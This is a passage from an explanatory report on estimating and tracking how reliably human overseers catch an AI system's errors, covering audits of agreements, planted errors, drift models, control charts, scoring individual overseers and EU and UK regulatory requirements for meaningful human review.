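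The limit applies when an expert labels a random sample of an AI's outputs as right or wrong to estimate its average accuracy. The savings can be larger if the judge is more accurate than the AI, or if the expert chooses which items to check, as the Neyman row shows. At best, a weak judge flags every wrong output and an equal number of right ones. Random labelling then saves about half the labels, while an expert who concentrated on the flagged items would need far fewer. However, nobody knows in advance that the unflagged items are all correct.

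Actual savings are often smaller or negative. Choi and colleagues tested 56 pairs of a judge and a model it evaluated on one set of exam questions. Misclassification correction needed fewer human labels than direct auditing for only six pairs, and in the best case direct auditing needed 1.45 times as many. On a second set of questions with images, the correction didn't save labels for any pair. This fits the theory, because with randomly chosen labels the correction beats direct auditing only when ρ² is above one half.

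### Fixing some labels in the Dawid-Skene model

Verified labels can also go into the Dawid-Skene model. The EM algorithm keeps each verified item's weight fixed at 1 or 0 and estimates the other items' weights as before. *Evaluating Multiple Models Using Labeled and Unlabeled Data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) uses a related model for classifiers that report probabilities, without assuming that they err independently. With 20 to 100 labelled items and 1,000 unlabelled ones, its estimation error was 5.1 times smaller than when using the labels alone.

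Making the error 5.1 times smaller would otherwise take about 26 times as many labels, far more than twice as many. This doesn't contradict Dorner and colleagues, because several classifiers together can be more accurate than the one being evaluated, and the method also relies on its model of the scores being right. A decision to accept or override gives less information than a probability, so the gain would probably be smaller for overseers who only make such decisions.

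A model with the wrong structure can give wrong estimates even when the labels are verified. In the earlier example where overseer A and the AI share errors, A's true catch rate is 72%. If an expert verified every item, a model that assumes independent errors would get A's sensitivity and specificity right but still calculate a catch rate of 92%. The analyst needs to either add a covariance between A and the AI, which the verified items can now determine, or count how many of the AI's errors A missed. Among 400 random verified items, the AI would be wrong on about 40, and A would miss about 11 of those.

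### Auditors who make mistakes

The audit of agreements is highly sensitive to the expert's own mistakes because real errors are rare among agreements. Suppose she marks 90% of wrong outputs as wrong, but also 1% of correct ones. Choi and colleagues correct for this with the misclassification formula. The estimated error rate among agreements falls from 2% to (0.02 − 0.01)/(0.90 − 0.01) = 1.1%, or from 194 missed errors to 109. The estimated error rate among overrides rises from 60% to 66%, which gives 199 caught errors. The overseer's estimated catch rate rises from 48% to 65%.

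The correction assumes that the expert is equally reliable in both groups, which is doubtful. Both the overseer and the AI missed the errors among the agreements, so the expert may well miss them too. If she never marks a correct output as wrong but notices only half of these errors, there are really 388 of them, and the catch rate is 32%.

A second expert should check the eight errors and also some of the agreements that the first expert passed. Checking only the eight errors would remove false alarms but not find the errors that the first expert missed, which repeats the mistake of discrepant analysis on a smaller scale.

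Äijö, Elgort and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard*, studied the problem in radiology, where colleagues check each other's readings. In their simulation, 100 radiologists each misgraded 17% of scans, and the reviewers had error rates of 13% to 22%. Each method used 9,000 reviews in total:

| Method | Median error in the estimated error rate |
|---|---|
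| Reviewers who are never wrong | 0.0 points |
| One reviewer per scan | +9.4 points |
| Majority of three reviewers | +2.9 points |
| One reviewer per scan, with a correction | −0.6 points |

With one reviewer per scan, the reviewer's mistakes count against the radiologist, so a 17% error rate looks like 26%. To correct this, Äijö and colleagues had three reviewers grade each of 300 scans and fitted a latent-class model to estimate everyone's error rates. They then calculated how likely each person was to be right in each later disagreement. For example, if the radiologist graded a scan 0 and the reviewer graded it 1, there was a 60% chance that the reviewer was right, a 34% chance that the radiologist was right, and a 6% chance that neither was.

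The simulation favours the correction in two ways. First, the radiologists and reviewers made their errors independently once the true grade was fixed, as the model assumes. Real reviewers who trained alongside the radiologists would probably share some of their errors. Second, all 100 radiologists had the same true error rate, so a method that pulls their estimates towards the average couldn't do any harm.

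### Hiding the earlier decisions

An expert who sees that the overseer and the AI agreed may be inclined to agree too. If this led her to overlook four of the eight errors in the worked example, the estimated number of missed errors would fall to 97 and the estimated catch rate would rise to 65%. Accordingly, under the FDA's definition, a reference standard doesn't take the new test's result into account.

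Where possible, the expert should give her own answer without seeing the AI's answer or the overseer's decision. For work such as code review, she has to see the AI's output, but the organisation can still hide whether the overseer accepted it. It should also mix overrides and agreements in one shuffled queue, since a batch of only overrides reveals the decision. The overseer's stated reason for an override can contain useful facts, so the expert can read it after recording her first answer and then revise that answer if needed. The organisation should log both answers, because frequent changes would show how much the overseer's decision influences her.

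## Tracking overseer reliability during deployment

An audit or a batch of planted errors measures overseers' reliability during one period, but the overseers, the AI and the caseload may all change afterwards. The override rate is the easiest measure to track from month to month because it is already logged.

Suppose an AI is wrong on 10% of 10,000 items a month. Its overseers catch half of these errors and wrongly override 1% of the correct outputs, so their override rate is 0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 5.9%. Some months later it has fallen to 3.45%. Two very different explanations fit this exactly:

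| | At the start | The AI improved | The overseers got worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| Catch rate | 50% | 50% | 25.5% |
| False-override rate | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Override rate | 5.9% | 3.45% | 3.45% |
| AI errors that get through | 500 | 250 | 745 |

The number of errors that get through has halved in the first case and risen by about half in the second. Asking a senior colleague to check the overrides wouldn't help tell the cases apart, because 250 of the 345 overrides would be correct in the first case and 255 in the second.

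The organisation could tell the two cases apart by planting 100 errors a month. Overseers would catch about 50 of them if only the AI had changed and about 26 if the overseers had got worse, with a standard error of 4 or 5 either way. If the organisation treats 37 or fewer catches as a sign of decline, it will draw the wrong conclusion less than 1% of the time in either case. It can then put the measured catch rate into (*r*−*f*)/(*s*−*f*) to find out whether the AI's error rate is 5% or 10%.

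### How quickly overseers change

An overseer's reliability can change within hours. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) cites a mammography study of 197 radiologists in which specificity was 83% in the early morning and 72% in the late morning. The paper also reports nine online workers who had passed a dataset's attention checks but whose accuracy at labelling simple pictures fell by more than 10 percentage points between the two halves of a session. The second finding is weaker evidence, because in a large crowd a few people's accuracy will fall that much by chance.

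In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people each completed six programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants fixed 28% of these defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing their first results. Every participant got this feedback, so some of the improvement may be due to practice.

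Alertness seemed to fade quickly. When a silent defect came right after a task where the checks had visibly failed, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. With one correct task in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Still, an organisation that tells overseers about each planted error shouldn't place the next one immediately afterwards, or it will measure them when they are most alert.

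Participants were poor judges of their own oversight. For 79% of the silent defects they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Time spent was more informative. It averaged 10.8 minutes for defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes for those they missed, though the first figure includes the time taken to make the fix. Gaze and heart-rate measurements didn't reliably distinguish fixed defects from missed ones.

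The Next Web (2026) quotes Amazon security executive Eric Brandwine as saying that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job at first but "pretty quickly" start doing a poor one. This is his opinion, but it is consistent with the Claude Code study, in which catch rates fell within sessions.

Overseers' skills may also fade over months. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a study of colonoscopy in several hospitals. After the hospitals introduced AI, doctors found a precancerous growth in 22.4% of examinations done without AI, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so a change in the patients or in the doctors' effort could also explain the fall.

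### A monthly monitoring scheme

An organisation can run planted errors, audits of agreements and blind second reviews all year, with a small random sample of each. The table shows the results it should expect in the two cases above:

| Monthly sample | The AI improved | The overseers got worse |
|---|---|---|
| 100 planted errors: number caught | 50 | 26 |
| 200 audited agreements: AI wrong | 5 | 15 |
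| 1,000 blind second reviews: reviewer disagrees with the AI | 35 | 59 |

The last row assumes that the second reviewers still have the original catch and false-override rates. It needs the most items because the AI's output is correct on most of them, and a second reviewer who agrees with a correct output tells us little about the AI's errors.

Planted errors and audits are worth using together because they fail in different ways. Overseers may learn to recognise planted errors, while auditors may miss the same difficult errors as the overseers. If overseers keep catching planted errors at the same rate but audits find more and more errors they missed, the planted errors have probably become too familiar or no longer resemble the AI's real mistakes.

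The mix of planted errors has to stay roughly the same from month to month. In Dissanayake and colleagues' study, participants fixed 8% of the silent defects in one task and 75% in another. If an organisation planted errors like these in equal numbers, the catch rate would be about 42%. If three-quarters were instead the harder kind, the rate would fall to 25% without any change in the overseers. The organisation should also spread the samples over the day and the week, to include times when overseers are tired as well as times when they are fresh.

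### Estimates that follow change, and alarms

Averaging a year of planted errors gives a precise catch rate but hides any change during the year. Using only the latest month shows changes but is noisy. A model with drifting reliability is a compromise. If the overseers catch $x_t$ of $n_t$ planted errors in month *t*, then

$$x_t \sim \text{Binomial}(n_t, s_t), \qquad \log\frac{s_t}{1-s_t} = \log\frac{s_{t-1}}{1-s_{t-1}} + \eta_t, \qquad \eta_t \sim N(0,\sigma^2).$$

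Each month, the catch rate $s_t$ changes from its previous value by a random amount whose typical size is σ. It might change because labellers learn, their knowledge goes out of date, or new people replace old ones (*A Streaming Algorithm for Crowdsourced Data Classification*, 2016). The same idea works for error rates estimated without an answer key. The method in *A Light-weight, Effective and Efficient Model for Label Aggregation in Crowdsourcing* (2022) updates its estimate of each worker's accuracy after every task.

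Suppose 100 planted errors give a standard error of 5 points, and the true catch rate typically moves by 3 points a month. The best estimate weights the newest month's result at 45% and the previous estimate at 55%, which lowers the standard error to 3.3 points. But this smoothing responds slowly to sudden changes. If the catch rate dropped from 50% to 25.5% overnight, the estimate would be 39% after one month and 33% after two.

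For this reason a separate alarm helps. The simplest is a control chart, which flags any month in which catches fall more than three standard errors below normal (here, fewer than 35 catches). It would almost certainly flag a fall in the catch rate to 25.5% in the first month, and it would hardly ever give a false alarm. However, if the catch rate fell only to 40%, the chart would have a 13% chance of flagging it in any given month.

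A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects smaller declines sooner because it adds up evidence across months. One version starts at zero and never goes below it. It adds 1 point for each planted error that overseers miss, subtracts 2 for each one they catch, and raises an alarm at 11 points.

| True catch rate | Average number of planted errors before the alarm | At 100 a month |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (no change) | 1,192 | 12 months |
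| 40% | 172 | 7 weeks |
| 25.5% | 34 | 10 days |

This also produces about one false alarm a year. These figures assume that the planted errors are equally difficult and that overseers miss them independently. If several difficult errors arrive together, the resulting run of misses will cause extra false alarms.

### Refitting after a model update

An update to the AI can change the catch rate even if the overseers work exactly as before. Take the earlier overseer with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95, at a prevalence of 10%. The AI has a sensitivity of 0.80, and an update raises its specificity from 0.95 to 0.99:

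| | Before the update | After |
|---|---|---|
| AI's error rate | 6.5% | 2.9% |
| Overseer's catch rate | 87% | 78% |
| AI errors that get through, per 1,000 | 8.3 | 6.5 |

The update removed most of the AI's false alarms, which were the errors the overseer found easiest to catch. Her catch rate fell as a result, but fewer errors now get through, and there is no reason to retrain her.

*An Adaptive Method for Weak Supervision with Drifting Data* (2023) makes a similar point about automatic labellers, whose accuracy depends on the items they label. A rule that checks for a tail can't tell cats from dogs if every animal has one, but it becomes useful when more tailless dogs appear.

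After each update to the AI, the organisation should restart the control charts, re-estimate the AI's error table and replace old planted errors with mistakes the new version makes. The organisation will have few such mistakes at first, so it makes sense to audit more agreements in the first weeks. If the supplier updates the AI without notice, the organisation can run a fixed set of test items through it every day and treat any change in the answers as a sign of a possible new version.

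### Poor discrimination or a higher threshold

When overseers start to catch fewer errors, *d′* (discrimination) and *c* (reluctance to override) can show whether they need help recognising errors or have just become slower to object. If the catch rate falls from 50% to 25.5%, the false-override rate shows which one changed:

| | Catch rate | False-override rate | *d′* | *c* | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
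| At the start | 50% | 1% | 2.33 | 1.16 | 5.9% |
| Higher threshold only | 25.5% | 0.14% | 2.33 | 1.82 | 2.7% |
| Worse discrimination only | 25.5% | 4.8% | 1.01 | 1.16 | 6.9% |

In the last row, the overseers catch half as many errors as before, but the override rate goes up. An organisation that watched only for falling override rates would think the overseers had become more careful. In the original example, the false-override rate stayed at 1%, which gives a *d′* of 1.67 and a *c* of 1.49, so the overseers had become both less able to spot errors and more reluctant to object.

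Gan and Gan calculate that 100 cases with errors and 100 without give a standard error of about 0.25 for *d′* when people catch half of the errors and flag 5% of the correct cases. This is precise enough to distinguish a *d′* of 2.33 from one of 1.01, but not to detect small monthly changes. If the false-override rate is near 1%, 100 correct outputs would contain only about one false override, so audited overrides are better for estimating that rate.

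Training overseers to recognise errors makes sense when *d′* has fallen. When only *c* has risen, they may need more time, a clearer idea of the harm a missed error can do, or reassurance that nobody will blame them for a false override. The way the screen presents information may also be the cause. In *Beyond Accuracy*, language-model overseers continued to detect more than 99% of planted errors while their false rejections rose. Labelling each piece of evidence with the option it described sharply reduced the false rejections without retraining.

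Gan and Gan also suggest a test for over-reliance on tools that help people find errors. The organisation scores the person alone, the tool alone and the two together on comparable new cases. If the person and the tool have independent evidence and the person uses all of it, the square of their joint *d′* equals the sum of the squares of their separate *d′* values, so a person with a *d′* of 1.6 and a tool with 2.5 should reach about 3.0 together. A lower result means that they share evidence or that the person isn't using the tool well, for example because she defers to it. The test doesn't show which, and it works properly only if the tool gives a graded score rather than a simple warning.

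### Scoring individual overseers

One hundred planted errors a month may be plenty for estimating a group's catch rate, but split among ten overseers, they give only a rough estimate for each person. If an overseer's true catch rate is 50%, an estimate from ten planted errors has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.5\times0.5/10}$, or about 16 percentage points.

Rankings based on such scores mostly reflect luck. Suppose 20 overseers all have a true catch rate of 50%. The chance that at least one of them catches eight or more out of ten is two in three, and so is the chance that at least one catches two or fewer. A manager might well promote the first and retrain the second. The second person's score would probably rise on a retest even if the training had taught them nothing, so the training would seem to have worked. To find out whether it works, the organisation should give it to a random half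 of the low scorers and compare the two halves' later scores.

Pooling makes the individual estimates less extreme. If *m* is the group's average catch rate and τ is the standard deviation of the overseers' true rates, then an overseer with an observed rate $\hat s$ on *n* planted errors gets the estimate

$$m + w(\hat s - m), \qquad w = \frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2 + m(1-m)/n}.$$

With *m* = 50%, τ = 10 points and *n* = 10, the weight *w* is 0.29. An overseer who caught eight of the ten planted errors gets an estimate of 59%, and one who caught two gets 41%. With 100 planted errors, the weight is 0.80, and an observed rate of 80% gives an estimate of 74%. This weight is the same quantity as the reliability of the airport screeners' scores, so 0.29 is far too low for decisions about someone's job.

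When every overseer has seen the same number of planted errors, pooling shrinks the gaps between their estimated scores but leaves their ranking unchanged. With these numbers, the higher scorer of two overseers is the better one about 68% of the time after ten planted errors each, and 85% of the time after 100. Pooling can also hide someone who is much worse than the rest, so when an overseer scores very low, it makes sense to plant more errors for that person before deciding anything. Overseers who do different kinds of work need separate groups, because otherwise the model will pull the estimate for someone with a difficult queue towards an average that doesn't apply to her.

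Some production systems already score the reliability of individual people. In the system described in *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026), people help sort shop products into categories for price statistics. The system keeps an audited reliability score for each person and gives more weight to labels from people with higher scores. A single score per person is convenient for combining labels, but it doesn't provide enough information to decide what help an overseer needs.

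### How overseers adapt to being scored

An overseer scored on agreement with the AI can get a perfect score by approving everything. Scoring her on the number of overrides is hardly better. Suppose the overseers whose catch rate has fallen to 25.5% have to bring their override rate back up to 6%, which takes 255 more overrides a month. If they pick these at random from the outputs they would have approved, they will catch about 20 more errors and wrongly override about 235 correct outputs.

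A manager might instead count only the overrides that a senior colleague upholds. This discourages careless objections, but an overseer can then protect her record by overriding only when she is nearly certain and letting doubtful cases through.

A better score counts both missed errors and false overrides, weighted by what they cost. If a missed error costs $C_M$ and a false override costs $C_F$, the overseer should object whenever the chance that the AI is wrong exceeds

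$$\frac{C_F}{C_F+C_M}.$$

If missing an error is nine times as bad as objecting needlessly, an overseer should object whenever she thinks the chance of an error is above 10%. Many overseers are probably never told a figure like this and have to guess how cautious their employer wants them to be. Reliability scores should come from planted items and random audits, not from escalated cases.

### Monitoring the AI with other models

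Tracking the AI's accuracy separately is another way to interpret a falling override rate. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* for a commercial system that looks for bleeding in the brain. They trained five other models on the same task, ran them on 2,919 CT scans and counted how many agreed with the commercial system.

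| | Commercial AI right | Commercial AI wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five models agreed with it | 1,479 | 138 | 8.5% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 35% |

Agreement was clearly informative, but 138 of the commercial system's 592 errors (23%) occurred where all five models agreed with it. These cases were mostly very small bleeds or features that closely resembled bleeds. Human readers could easily misread the same cases, so this kind of monitoring is weakest on cases where human oversight is probably weakest too.

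The usefulness of the warnings depended on how common bleeding was. When the commercial system reported a bleed and prevalence was 5%, acting on the warnings improved accuracy by 38% in relative terms, with false alarms on 0.14% of cases. When it reported no bleed, the improvement was 0.41%, with false alarms on 1.4% of cases. Fang and colleagues measured this on an existing set of scans and assumed that a radiologist would correct every flagged error.

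Hospitals can also monitor an AI by comparing its output with radiologists' reports. In *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025), Rohren and colleagues used GPT-4o to read the reports of 332,809 head scans from 37 radiology practices and compared them with the output of a commercial bleed detector. No one had to label scans by hand, but this method treats the overseers' reports as the correct answers. If radiologists begin to copy the AI's mistakes, the AI will seem to improve, and the hospital will have no sign that oversight is getting worse.

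### What regulators ask for

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act doesn't set a minimum share of AI errors that overseers must catch. Gan and Gan point out that it also doesn't specify how to maintain overseers' competence once the AI does the routine work.

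According to SpringLex's *Article 72 Post-market monitoring by providers* (2024), Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime once it is on the market, and some of the data may come from the organisations that use it. Override logs and audit results would be obvious data to include. The European Commission must publish guidance with a template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX*.

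Most of this is not yet binding. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026), the high-risk obligations now apply from 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Stand-alone systems include those used in employment, education and migration (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

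Data-protection law already applies, and it concerns overrides more directly. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) links an €825 million fine on Uber to Article 22. An organisation can avoid the restriction by involving a person, but only if the involvement is meaningful.

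Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) summarises the view of the UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with an AI and can't show that they really assessed its recommendations. The ICO also said organisations shouldn't penalise reviewers for overriding the AI. In its audit advice, *Human review*, the ICO tells organisations to log each override with the reason and to keep caseloads manageable. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which reviewers are given deliberately misleading information, much like planted errors.

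An average override rate can hide decisions that a person barely reviews. In recruitment, for example, the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager who studies the candidates that a tool marks green but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The regulator considers the red rejections solely automated, even though the same manager makes real decisions about the green candidates. An organisation should therefore calculate override rates, review times and catch rates separately for each band of the AI's scores.

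UK law now defines a solely automated decision as one without meaningful human involvement. Freeths' *ICO consults on updated automated decision making and profiling guidance* reports that the ICO consulted on new guidance until 29 May 2026. Under the draft, reviewers should be trained and qualified, and occasional spot checks aren't sufficient, according to Slaughter and May's *New ICO guidance on ADM*. In November, the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the final version as forthcoming.

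When reviewers rarely override an AI because it is usually right, their organisation would have a much stronger case if it could show that they catch most planted errors.

### Which decisions the estimates can support

| Decision | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| Retrain overseers | *d′* has fallen for a particular kind of error |
| Change staffing | Catch rate on comparable planted errors falls with workload or time of day |
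| Route items differently | Catch rates differ by type of item, with enough data for each |
| Add a check | The new check catches planted errors that overseers miss, with few false alarms |
| Replace overseers with a check | The check catches more real and planted errors, including most of those that overseers catch |

Retraining sometimes requires practice more than instruction. Gan and Gan note that licensed operators of US nuclear reactors must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts a quarter to stay active. An organisation could similarly have overseers do some of the work without the AI, and test whether this maintains their unaided *d′*.

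Neither override rates nor an AI's accuracy can show how many overseers it needs. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its work and the other 29.6%, a difference of 960 reviews for every 10,000 tasks. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that oversight can be overloaded long before anything visibly goes wrong, so waiting for a serious failure before hiring is risky.

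Mou and colleagues built a system that routes each case to the AI or a person, based partly on whether the person's recent answers were right. In tests on everyday pictures, chest X-rays and hate speech, it did better than methods that assume fixed reliability, though the people were simulated. In practice, an organisation would need planted items or quick audits to know whether recent answers were right. Routing also distorts later comparisons, because overseers who get the hardest cases will seem to get worse. All overseers should therefore see the same mix of planted errors, whatever cases they normally get.

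When an organisation adds or replaces a check, it should run the new check and the overseers on the same errors and count those that both miss, since separate catch rates don't show this overlap. It should also keep testing the overseers without the check. In Gan and Gan's simulation, an organisation with a very good automated checker caught 99.3% of errors while the checker worked, but it let its people's skills lapse and caught only 21.5% when the checker first failed. With a weaker checker, the figures were 86.8% and 75.0%.
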